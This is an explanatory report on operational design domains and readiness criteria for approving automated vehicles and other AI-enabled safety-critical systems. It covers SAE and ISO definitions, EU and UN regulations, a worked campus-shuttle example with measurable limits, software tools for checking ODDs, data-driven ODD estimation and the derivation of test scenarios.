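# Operational design domains and readiness criteria for approving AI-enabled safety-critical systems

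## What an operational design domain is and why approval depends on it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated system to work. For a driverless bus, the conditions might include a particular route, daylight, roads free of snow and a top speed. The term comes from road vehicles, but other complex systems need an ODD too. Nobody can show that a complex machine is safe everywhere, so its maker has to say where the claim of safety applies, and regulators and buyers have to judge the machine against that statement. They do so using readiness criteria, which are stated conditions that a system must meet, with evidence for each, before it moves to the next stage of use.

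### The definition

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, uses nearly the same wording.

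A driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital might be limited to its two-kilometre route (a geographical condition), to daylight (a time-of-day condition), and to weather with no snow and at most moderate rain (an environmental condition). The road must also have marked stops (a required presence) and no tram crossing (a required absence). Since the list in the definition is open, the manufacturer can add a top speed of 25 km/h. All these conditions must hold at once, so even at noon on a bright, dry day the shuttle is outside its ODD if a diversion has sent it one street away from its route. For this reason, SAE International treats a feature as having a single ODD with many variables, rather than separate ODDs for weather and roads. A separate standard, ISO 34503, covers how to write the variables down.

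An ODD records a manufacturer's decision about the conditions a system is designed for. SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can shape this decision, as well as technical limits. The breadth of an ODD therefore does not prove that the system works within it or would fail outside it. An ODD also belongs to a feature rather than a vehicle, so one car's motorway and parking features can each have their own.

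### The driving task, the levels and the safe stop

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within an ODD. The task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination or when to travel.

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by whether a person or the system performs each part of the driving task and the "fallback", the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD.

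| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 3 system can ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 system has to manage without human help, so its passengers may sleep. Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in the last column. A Level 4 system can drive only within its domain, while a Level 5 system can drive on any road, in any conditions, that a typically skilled human could manage.

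A regulator learns very little from "Level 4" alone. Airport people movers on enclosed tracks have met the Level 4 description for decades, yet SAE International regards a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather as much harder to build than these. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) obscures this point by tying Levels 4 and 5 to "open worlds", meaning places that nobody has fully mapped and modelled. That definition fits a robotaxi but not a people mover, which runs in an almost closed environment.

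When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has gone wrong, it may stop in its lane, leave the traffic lanes first or return to the depot. Stopping does not remove the risk, since another vehicle can still rear-end a shuttle stopped in a fast lane. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions, because a vehicle can degrade in many ways and the best available stop depends on how it has degraded.

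### How much risk is unreasonable

A system can be approved even if some risk remains. The National Academies treat risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that context. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission considers the overall risk to occupants and other road users unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

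The EU definition leaves unclear whether the human in that comparison is a competent driver or an average one. UN News (2026) reports a more specific standard in the UN regulation on automated driving, which requires an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A competent driver is presumably harder to beat than an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Because the comparison is tied to the ODD, the benchmark for the station shuttle is a human-driven minibus on similar roads at similar speeds, not the national accident rate. A manufacturer that shrinks the domain to quiet streets in daylight makes its system's task easier, but probably also makes the human benchmark harder to meet.

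### Three uses of an ODD

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, has to hold only for the conditions declared in the system's operational design domain (ODD). According to *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, this limit is legitimate only if the system has strategies for staying within the ODD throughout its operation.

An ODD limits the conditions in which a system may operate, but it also commits the manufacturer to handling what can reasonably be expected within them. Under the UN rules on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, an assistance system responds to common situations and leaves the driver responsible, whereas an ADS by definition manages every reasonably expected situation in its ODD. A manufacturer that declares "urban streets" must therefore account for cyclists, double-parked vans and children running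 into the road, whether or not it lists them.

The ODD also determines which tests apply. Automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, is an example. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the 2022 rules, the manufacturer selects test scenarios according to the ODD, and the approval authority can require others that fall within it. If the car park has ramps, one test puts an obstacle within a metre of the point where a downward ramp levels out. This test does not apply to a flat car park.

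In service, the system itself must stay within the ODD. SAE International describes Level 3 and 4 features as designed to prevent their own use outside the ODD and to enforce its limits while engaged. A brief lapse in the required conditions need not count as an exit. In one SAE example, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines meets a short stretch of worn paint and continues by using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it asks the person to take over. The European Commission likewise lets a self-parking car continue if it only appeared to leave the ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, and the car then confirms that it is inside.

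Under guidance from the University of York, the developer must show that the vehicle operates safely within its operational design domain (ODD), detects when the defined conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands over to a human driver. If there is too little evidence that the vehicle is safe within the ODD, the developer may have to narrow the ODD further, unless they can improve the system or collect more evidence.

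### What the designer assumed, what the site contains and what is happening now

An ODD describes a design rather than an actual place. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from a British vehicle-engineering company, therefore proposes a companion term, "target operational domain", for the conditions that occur where a buyer or operator wants to use the system. At any given moment, the vehicle faces one particular set of conditions, which may be rare even for that site.

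Suppose the hospital wants its shuttle to run until eight in the evening. In December, the target domain then includes darkness, but the ODD does not. Anyone can find this mismatch on paper months before the first passenger boards, and buyers have methods for finding such gaps. But if a water main bursts on a June morning, the site no longer meets the ODD, though it did when the authority gave its permission, and only the vehicle or its operator can notice the change.

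*D* denotes the ODD, *T* the target domain and *c(t)* the conditions at time *t*. Planners want *T* to lie wholly inside *D*. The vehicle has to check whether *c(t)* is in *D* and respond when it is not. It needs this check even when *T* lies inside *D*, because *T* is only a forecast of the conditions. The planners' check is also needed, because a shuttle that correctly stops at dusk every evening, as designed, still cannot provide an evening service.

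### Type approval, operating permits and who decides what

In type approval, an authority certifies that a vehicle design meets the rules, while an operating permit allows a particular service in a particular place. HORIBA MIRA similarly separates vehicle type approval from a "deployment approval", which assesses the vehicle in its expected environment. In its scheme, monitoring, remedial action and control of changes follow both approvals.

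EU law separates approval of an automated driving system (ADS) from permission to operate it in a particular place. The 2022 regulation covers type approval of the ADS, while Member States keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. Member States need not set aside any areas or routes, so a shuttle can hold a valid EU type approval and have nowhere to operate. The EU has also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission began lifting this cap in March 2026, starting with valet parking.

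On 30 July 2026, the United Nations circulated draft Regulation No. 185 on the approval of automated driving systems (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so the outcome will not be known before the end of January 2027. A parallel text, the draft global technical regulation, also requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. With so many instruments, gaps between them are likely. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) looks for mismatches between the regulations and proposes a remedy in which the ODD is central.

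The manufacturer sets the operational design domain, the level of automation and the proper use of the feature. For valet parking, it also specifies the maximum speed, up to a legal cap of 30 km/h, and the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to. It remains solely responsible for compliance with the valet-parking rules even when other firms run the service. The approval authority assesses the evidence and, for valet parking, sets the pass and fail criteria. National or local authorities decide whether and where a service may run.

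Operators decide each day whether a vehicle goes out. ISO and SAE International use the term "dispatching entity" for whoever verifies that each vehicle is ready before engaging its ADS, and they include maintenance, remote assistance and dealing with the emergency services in fleet operations. The buyer, often a city or a transport agency, sets the target domain by choosing the site, the hours and the service it wants. No other party can do this for the buyer, and a buyer that leaves it to the supplier will tend to receive the supplier's ODD in place of its own requirements.

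The National Academies observe that the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in development, while the road-vehicle regulator more often does so near the end. Their committee wants oversight to shift from investigating accidents afterwards towards having manufacturers demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use.

### Why learned components make the boundary hard to draw

Engineers have long stated the conditions in which equipment works, such as a temperature range of −20 to 40 °C for a pump. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, explain why such limits are dependable. Engineers build the physical parts to work in the range, a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it, and a human operator understands the surroundings in roughly the way the designers did.

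Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from example data, upsets this arrangement. A neural network that recognises pedestrians processes arrays of numbers without understanding the context in which it operates, and the inputs on which it performs well need not match any human category such as "daylight" or "light rain". Ryan and McDermid conclude that there are two domains, the one people wrote down and the one the model learned. In their example, an image-recognition model labelled street art on a building as a bus. No sensible urban ODD would exclude painted walls, so the error happened inside the declared domain and a boundary check would not have caught it.

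They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The automated system kept reclassifying a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost track of the person's path each time, and failed to warn a distracted safety driver. The case shows that a learned component can contribute to a fatal collision, though the driver's inattention also contributed. Two examples are not enough to show how common such mismatches are.

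The National Academies reach a similar view by arguing more generally that a learned model is untrustworthy on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. Coverage is hard to define for camera or lidar data because each image consists of so many numbers that every image lies far from every other. An engineer can see that 15 °C lies between 10 °C and 20 °C, but street scenes have no comparable ordering from which to infer that a model that handles two of them will handle a third. Developers also often train on data collected for another purpose, and existing methods have difficulty judging whether a new input resembles the training data.

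Performance inside the range is uncertain too. The committee compares an error rate of 5%, which it considers excellent on the standard image recognition test ImageNet, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems in conventional safety engineering. The comparison is loose because one mislabeled photograph is not a dangerous failure, and a vehicle sees the same pedestrian in many successive images, often through several kinds of sensor. But the gap is so large that the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it. It wants the rest of the system to allow for uncertain perception, for example by slowing down and leaving more room around objects the vehicle cannot identify.

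Ryan and McDermid argue that refining the human description of the ODD, testing more unusual cases and adding training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They would still design the model from the human description, but then test it to find the domain it has learned, and manage the gaps between the two elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only for gaps that pose a severe risk and that nothing else handles better, partly because each retraining can shift the learned domain again. They say they do not know how feasible this is. If they are right, a monitor designed to detect only fog and rain, because people find those difficult, may be checking for the wrong conditions.

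## How to specify the operating conditions

Design starts from a written description of the operating conditions. The description needs a shared vocabulary so that the manufacturer, the city and the approval authority interpret it the same way. It also needs numerical limits, or nobody can tell whether a vehicle driving in wet weather is within the described conditions.

### A shared vocabulary

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503, supplies the vocabulary. It is a taxonomy, a tree in which broad attributes branch into narrower ones, with rules for writing an ODD from them. The tree has three main branches:

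- **Scenery** is everything that stays in one place: zones, the drivable area, junctions, special structures such as tunnels and rail crossings, ordinary roadside structures, and temporary ones such as roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Traffic lights and opening bridges count as scenery because their position is fixed, even though their state changes. The drivable area is subdivided the most, into road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Zones include school zones, mobile work zones and "interference zones", where tall buildings or dense foliage disrupt signals.

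Much of this structure comes from PAS 1883, a specification for BSI, the British standards body. Khastgir (2020) had already used the same three branches there, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the new guide covers detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time, as well as extra attributes for vehicle types and vulnerable road users.

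Anyone may extend the tree, provided they justify each new attribute and put it on the right branch. ISO also lets users choose how much detail to give, so a city council can write a short ODD for a tender and a manufacturer can write a long one for a safety case. But a broad attribute includes everything beneath it in the tree. A manufacturer that writes only "rainfall" has claimed that its vehicle can drive in any rain, even a cloudburst. If the vehicle can manage only light rain, the ODD has to specify that and give the rate, which in ISO's example is less than 2.5 mm/h.

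The standard requires an objective measurement for every attribute. It does not cover how to test the attributes, and it sets no requirements for monitoring them, so two well-written ODDs may still be supported by very different evidence.

### From words to measurements

A rainfall rate in millimetres per hour is a better specification than "light rain" because both people and the vehicle can check it with an instrument. Two competent people can disagree about whether the same rain is light, and a vehicle cannot check such a description at all.

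A rainfall rate is incomplete without its averaging period. Suppose 2 mm of rain falls in two minutes and the next 58 minutes are dry. The average is 2 mm/h over the hour, which is light rain, but 60 mm/h over the two wet minutes, which Khastgir classes as violent. The area matters too, since rain can vary over tens of metres and a weather radar averages over a much larger square. PAS 1883 therefore required any statement of rainfall intensity to include the time interval and spatial scale, and warned that the rate at the vehicle's exact position could be far higher than the stated figure.

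The 2020 specification gave these measures and bands, some of them optional:

| Condition | Measure | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm/h, with averaging period and area | Light below 2.5; moderate 2.5–7.6; heavy 7.6–50; violent 50–100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Wind | m/s, as a mean over 2–10 minutes and a 3-second gust | Thirteen, from calm (up to 0.2) to hurricane force (32.7 and above) |
| Snowfall | Visibility to a human observer | Light above 1 km; moderate 0.5–1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
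| Fog and mist | Meteorological optical range, in metres | None |
| Light | Lux | Day above 2,000; low light 1–2,000; night below 1 |

Snow is not specified by rate because snowfall is hard to measure directly, and because the problem may be snow building up on surfaces rather than snow in the air. Meteorological optical range is the distance over which the air reduces a standard beam of light to 5% of its strength. It suits cameras, but human visibility applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths. An ODD that limits fog to "visibility of at least 200 m" may therefore be of little use for a vehicle that relies on radar.

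Khastgir includes a real ODD, from the Capri project's off-road shuttle trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. It allowed shared space but no public roads, rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s, light and moderate snow, and driving by day or night. It allowed surface cracks but not potholes, ruts, ice or flooding. The rain limit shows why a number works better than a category. A limit of 10 mm/h is near the bottom of the "heavy" band, so "moderate rain" would have been too strict and "heavy rain" would have allowed five times as much. But the example omits the interval and area that the same document requires for a rain limit. The checklist also permits snow and standing water in "small depths only" without giving a depth, and the text version leaves out that qualification.

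### Conditions that nobody listed

No list of operating conditions is complete, so an ODD needs a rule for conditions it doesn't list. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only the conditions they list, from permissive definitions, which include everything except the conditions they list. Restrictive definitions are also called inclusive because they list what is included, and permissive definitions are called exclusive because they list what is excluded.

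Suppose smoke from a grass fire drifts across a route, and the ODD doesn't mention smoke. Under a restrictive definition, the vehicle is outside its ODD and should stop. Under a permissive one, it is inside, and the manufacturer must have made it safe in smoke. The restrictive definition is less cautious than it looks, because it protects people only if the vehicle detects the smoke, and developers don't add detectors for conditions they haven't thought of.

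Neither rule is practical if taken literally. A restrictive list would have to name every harmless thing on a street, including pigeons, or the vehicle would keep stopping, and a permissive list would have to name every hazard. ISO provides for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and its rule for zones is permissive. If an ODD names a zone, everything inside the zone belongs to the ODD unless the author excludes it. Naming "the campus", for example, includes its loading bay.

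ISO also lets authors leave out attributes that are irrelevant to the system, depending on the format. A missing entry for hail could then mean that hail makes no difference or that nobody considered it. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by stating which rule applies to which branch. A restrictive rule seems better for weather and road types, which have few enough possibilities to list. It works poorly for road users, because the manufacturer has to allow for the foreseeable ones even if the list omits them.

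### What EU law requires a vehicle to recognise

The 2022 EU regulation sets a minimum. The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle's ADS to recognise ODD conditions that include:

1. precipitation (rain and snow);
2. time of day;
3. light intensity, including when lighting devices are in use;
4. fog and mist;
5. road and lane markings;
6. road category, such as the number of lanes and whether they are separated;
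7. geographical area, if applicable.

The European Commission left this list alone when it amended the regulation in 2026.

The list of operating conditions has no units or thresholds; the manufacturer sets those. One manufacturer could set its boundary at 2 mm/h of rain and another at 20 mm/h, and both could comply. The system then has to determine whether it may switch on, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the operational design domain (ODD). At the boundary, it has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition and warn the on-board or remote operator, if there is one.

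The list is shorter than the ISO tree and leaves out wind, ice on the road, connectivity and traffic density, although other parts of the regulation require the vehicle to respond to road users and obstacles. Since the list is open, a manufacturer can add these conditions, and an authority that receives an ODD with only the seven listed items has good reason to ask about ice. The words "if applicable" also allow an ODD that names no places, an issue that comes up again at approval.

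Operating conditions can limit how a vehicle drives without requiring it to stop. Under the same regulation, a vehicle's strategy for bad weather or an approaching boundary may include a temporary restriction, such as a lower top speed.

### A worked example: a campus shuttle

One example is an eight-seat shuttle that runs a 2 km loop around a university campus at up to 20 km/h, with five stops 400 m apart and a remote operator who can assist it. The figures below are invented, but a real manufacturer would have to justify its own and could sensibly start with stopping distance.

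For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, the European Commission caps combined horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² outside emergencies, where no specific traffic rule applies. If the shuttle takes time *t* to react and then brakes steadily at rate *a* from speed *v*, it stops in

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

With a one-second reaction and *a* = 2.4 m/s², the stopping distance is about 12 m from 20 km/h and 4.4 m from 10 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. If rain cuts the distance at which the sensors reliably detect a child to 10 m, the shuttle can no longer stop gently within that distance from 20 km/h, but it still can from 10 km/h. The rain limit for each speed is the rainfall rate at which the detection distance, minus a margin, equals the stopping distance. Engineers can find that rate by testing, which they could not do if the limit were "light rain".

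In the table, "safe stop" means a minimal risk condition, and "next stop" means the shuttle ends its trip at the next passenger stop.

| Attribute | Permitted range | How it is measured | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The mapped loop, within 0.3 m of the planned path | Satellite positioning, checked by laser scanner against a map | Safe stop; alert to remote operator |
| Road category | Private single-lane road, gradient up to 8% | Yearly site survey, and another after any roadworks | Operator suspends the service |
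| Markings | Edge lines visible along 80% of the last 50 m | Camera | 10 km/h below 90%; safe stop below 80% |
| Surface | Paved, above 3 °C, water up to 10 mm deep | Infrared thermometer; depth gauge at the lowest point | Next stop at 4 °C or 8 mm; safe stop at 3 °C or 10 mm |
| Time of day | 07:00–19:00 | Network clock | No departure after 18:45; safe stop at 19:00 |
| Light | At least 20 lux, including street lamps | Roof sensor, one-minute mean | Next stop at 30 lux; safe stop below 20 lux |
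| Rain | Up to 5 mm/h | Gauge beside the loop, one-minute mean | 10 km/h above 2.5 mm/h; next stop at 4 mm/h; safe stop above 5 mm/h |
| Snow | None falling | Precipitation sensor beside the gauge | No departure if forecast; safe stop if detected |
| Fog | Optical range of at least 200 m | Visibility sensor beside the loop | Next stop at 250 m; safe stop below 200 m |
| Wind | Mean up to 12 m/s, gusts up to 17 m/s | Mast 10 m high; ten-minute mean and 3-second gust | Next stop at 10 m/s mean; safe stop above either limit |
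| Connectivity | Gap of no more than 2 seconds in the link to the remote operator | Continuous signal check | Safe stop |
| People ahead | Up to 0.2 per square metre in the next 15 m | Laser scanner and camera count | 5 km/h above 0.1; safe stop above 0.2 |
| Own speed | Up to 20 km/h | Wheel sensors | Brakes back to the limit |

The shuttle needs the earlier thresholds because the law requires a safe stop at the boundary, and waiting until then will strand passengers between stops. ISO also calls for monitoring that forecasts a boundary early enough to respond. At 10 km/h in rain, the shuttle needs up to 2 minutes 24 seconds to cover the 400 m to the next stop. Rain from a large weather system may build slowly enough to allow this, but a thunderstorm may not, in which case the passengers have to wait at the roadside.

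Choosing an averaging period involves a similar trade-off. A ten-minute mean would miss the start of a downpour, but a one-minute mean fluctuates so much that the shuttle might repeatedly stop and start. One remedy is a separate rule for resuming, such as ten minutes below 3 mm/h. Another is to include duration in the boundary, as in ISO's example of an ODD that extends to two minutes of heavy rain. The instruments must also be sensitive enough. At 5 mm/h, less than a tenth of a millimetre falls in a minute, so a coarse gauge would register nothing.

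### Why combinations need their own limits

If each row is applied separately, the table permits a wet road, 0.09 people per square metre and a low winter sun at the same time, all at 20 km/h. Together they may be dangerous because they all reduce the same few metres of margin. A wet road lengthens an emergency stop and reflects sunlight into the camera. Low sun shortens the distance at which the camera detects people. In a crowd, people stand closer to the path and hide one another.

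When an ODD sets a separate limit for each attribute, it allows any permitted value of one attribute to occur with any permitted value of another. The worst conditions occur when several attributes are at their limits together, so the ODD also needs rules that exclude some combinations. Khastgir asks developers to consider weather conditions in combination, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, and notes that a checklist is easy to fill in but may miss dependencies that a written statement can capture. The specification's own example of such a statement allows motorways, but not in rain. ISO gives the example of a system limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

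The shuttle's rain row already contains a rule of this kind. If *v* is speed in km/h and *r* is rain in mm/h, it requires

*v* ≤ 20 and *r* ≤ 5 and (*r* ≤ 2.5 or *v* ≤ 10).

The manufacturer could add a speed limit of 10 km/h for when the road is wet and the sun is less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of straight ahead. If there are also more than 0.05 people per square metre, the shuttle waits at the next stop until the sun has moved or the crowd has gone.

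Thirteen attributes make 78 pairs and 286 triples, which is too many to write a rule for each. Engineers have to look for conditions that affect the same margin, as these three do, and rely on tests to find the combinations they did not foresee. How much of the ODD those tests reach depends on the coverage measure.

### Specifications that software can check

Written rules bring back ambiguity. The sample ODD in PAS 1883 permits curves with a "radius of curvature" of less than "1/500 m", which literally means a bend with a radius under 2 mm. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 m. An engineer corrects such a slip without noticing it, but a test generator would apply the limit as written.

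Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE and Mälardalen University, wrote the ISO taxonomy as a template in Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software. The template gives each attribute a type and, where it makes sense, a range. In their example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. Direction of travel has no default, so the ODD's author must choose left or right. The speed limit must be between 0 and a global maximum of 30. When they entered 31, Pkl did not produce the ODD and printed the broken rule with the file and line. A valid file can be exported to common data formats or drawn as a tree for people to review.

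These checks catch slips but not bad judgement, since a maximum speed of 30 passes even if the vehicle is unsafe at 30. The speed in the example also has no unit, so a value in miles per hour would pass too. Defaults can fill in values that nobody considered, so the researchers recommend setting safety-critical parameters explicitly. They judge that the method only partly meets their criteria for readability, management of safety requirements and support for testing. For instance, Pkl has no built-in version history, and the template does not refer directly to the taxonomy, so people have to preserve the meaning of each term when they translate it.

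A range check tests one value at a time, or a few that the author has linked. Checking whether a whole set of rules is consistent requires a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy every rule at once. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a file written in YAML, a readable text format of indented names and values, into SMT-LIB, a standard language for such problems, and passes the result to a solver called Z3. The industry body ASAM has a YAML format for ODDs, OpenODD, but fully aligning the tool with its latest version is left to future work.

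VeriODD uses a solver to check whether an ODD's rules are consistent and whether the current situation is within the ODD. For the first check, the solver searches for any conditions that satisfy the ODD. If there are none, the rules contradict one another. For the second, it adds the current conditions and searches again. In the paper's example, a parking assistant accepts spaces longer than 12 m on a curve, unless the surface is covered by a puddle or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a snow-covered 13 m space on the shoulder of a curve, the solver finds no solution, so the space is outside the ODD.

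The same example also shows that the wording matters. A snow-covered space away from the shoulder and the lane would pass, because the exclusion applies only when both its parts are true. An icy space on the shoulder would also pass, because the file mentions puddles and snow but not ice, and a permissive list allows whatever it doesn't exclude. If a sensor failed and the current conditions omitted the surface, the solver could fill in any surface that satisfied the rules and report that the space was acceptable. A safer check would test whether any conditions consistent with the sensor readings lie outside the ODD.

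The consistency check can also miss conflicts that arise only in particular situations. Suppose someone adds a rule that the shuttle must climb the campus hill at 12 km/h or more, to avoid delaying delivery vans. In 3 mm/h of rain the shuttle may not exceed 10 km/h, so no speed on the hill satisfies both rules. The basic check still passes because the ODD as a whole has solutions on any dry day. To find the conflict, an engineer has to have the solver check the specific case of the hill in 3 mm/h of rain.

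To show that the translation works, Rafie and colleagues report 145 tests that compare the tool's output with the expected output, as well as trials on a carmaker's confidential material. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against two ODDs, one with 6 variables and one with 1,000. The checking time rose roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results support using the tool to review specifications, but they don't show whether the limits in a file are safe.

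### Learning the conditions from data

Experts may not know how the conditions depend on one another, particularly when weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the ODD from records of operation instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, and the method draws a region around the points in five steps:

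1. Merge records that are identical to within the resolution of the instruments, so that a condition does not gain weight by being common.
2. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining point. Its value, the affinity, is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The function is wider where points lie close together and narrower around isolated ones.
3. Combine the separate affinities *α*ᵢ(*x*) into one score, *α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)). Two nearby records that each contribute 0.6 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.
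4. If there are records known to lie outside the ODD, narrow the functions nearest to them until the score there is below a set maximum.
5. Count a condition as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Records held back from the earlier steps fix the threshold, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of similar records in future.

A simpler method is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. The hull tends to include conditions that nobody has recorded. On an artificial domain made of two separate blobs, the overlap between the estimated and true regions, as a share of their combined area, was 0.855 for the new method and 0.488 for the hull. The new method's advantage over standard statistical methods is less clear. On the two-dimensional tests, it ranked points as inside or outside almost as well as the best of them. Its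 main attraction for certification is that the same data always give the same region.

The larger test used early versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose ODD was already known. The researchers built one region from 622,110 recorded states of the vertical component and another from 385,925 states of the horizontal one, then tested each on a million points. More than 99% of the points that the method classified as inside the ODD were inside it. But with a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of future records, the method correctly classified only 59% of the points inside the vertical component's known ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal component's. The 10% limit applies to future records that resemble past ones, whereas the test points were spread over the known ODD, including large parts that the recorded flights never visited.

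In a separate test on the vertical component, the researchers removed a region from the ODD and tried points from inside it. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of them. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples from the removed region. The method therefore excludes a region well when it has examples from it, but it cannot guarantee to exclude an unsafe region that is missing from the data.

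As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the learned ODD covers conditions with dense records, whether or not operation in them is safe. If the campus shuttle squeezed through lunchtime crowds for a year and avoided accidents only by luck, the learned ODD would include those crowds. It might exclude a safe but unusually hot afternoon simply because the year was cool. The researchers did not test the effect of mislabelled records or of conditions that change after the data were collected, and they regard the learned ODD as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert knowledge. For the shuttle, it may be most useful for checking the table. Engineers could investigate any cluster of records that no row permits and any permitted range that has no records.

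## How to turn the conditions into test scenarios

An ODD lists conditions, but a vehicle is tested on how it handles events, such as a van pulling out or a child running after a ball. The manufacturer therefore has to turn the conditions into scenarios before testing. An appendix to the European Commission's 2022 regulation sets out a procedure for this. The regulation itself contains a short list of scenarios, including lane changes, turns across traffic and pedestrians crossing, which apply wherever they are relevant to the ODD. The manufacturer generates the rest and documents its method.

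### Objects, events and responses

The manufacturer begins by listing the objects that the ODD may contain and what each might do. The Commission's example list has vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris, stray objects such as shopping trolleys, and signs and signals. The manufacturer then matches each event to a response, using the regulation's performance requirements and the traffic rules of the country. For the campus shuttle, part of the result might look like this:

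| Object | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Stops | Slow down, stop |
| Delivery van | Pulls into the road | Follow, slow down, stop |
| Pedestrian | Crosses away from a crossing | Yield, slow down, stop |
| Cyclist | Rides in the lane | Yield, follow |
| Dog | Runs into the road | Slow down, stop |

Every row except the last follows the Commission's examples. Those examples include no responses for animals or debris, so the manufacturer has to work them out itself.

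The ODD also determines which driving skills the vehicle needs. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of junctions without traffic lights. A vehicle whose ODD includes them may have to turn across oncoming traffic, whereas one confined to motorways may never need to.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

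The Commission sorts scenarios into three classes:

- **Nominal scenarios** are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical situations that the system meets in normal operation. A pedestrian crosses well ahead of the shuttle, in plain view.
- **Critical scenarios** involve very unlikely conditions or weaknesses in how the system copes with its surroundings, and lead to emergency operation. A van hides the pedestrian until the last moment, at dusk and in rain.
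- **Failure scenarios** involve a fault in the driving system or the vehicle. The laser scanner stops working as the pedestrian steps out.

If a vehicle relies on remote help, as the shuttle does, the manufacturer must also include failures of that help, such as a lost connection.

The term "reasonably foreseeable" has no precise boundary. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a continuum of braking by another vehicle. It runs from braking that the traffic requires, through unreasonably hard but somewhat likely braking, to a sudden cut-in with full braking on a clear, fast road, which they consider extremely unlikely. Somebody has to decide where on that continuum the manufacturer's duty ends, because the guidance gives no numerical threshold.

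### From a description to a test

Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator or a test team can run it. For the shuttle, the functional scenario is "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and crosses the shuttle's path". The other two levels could be:

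| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle's speed | 5–20 km/h, or 5–10 km/h if rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h | 20 km/h |
| Pedestrian's speed | 3–10 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Gap between van and shuttle's path | 0.5–2 m | 1 m |
| Shuttle's distance when the pedestrian comes into view | 4–30 m | 9 m |
| Rain | 0–5 mm/h | 2 mm/h |
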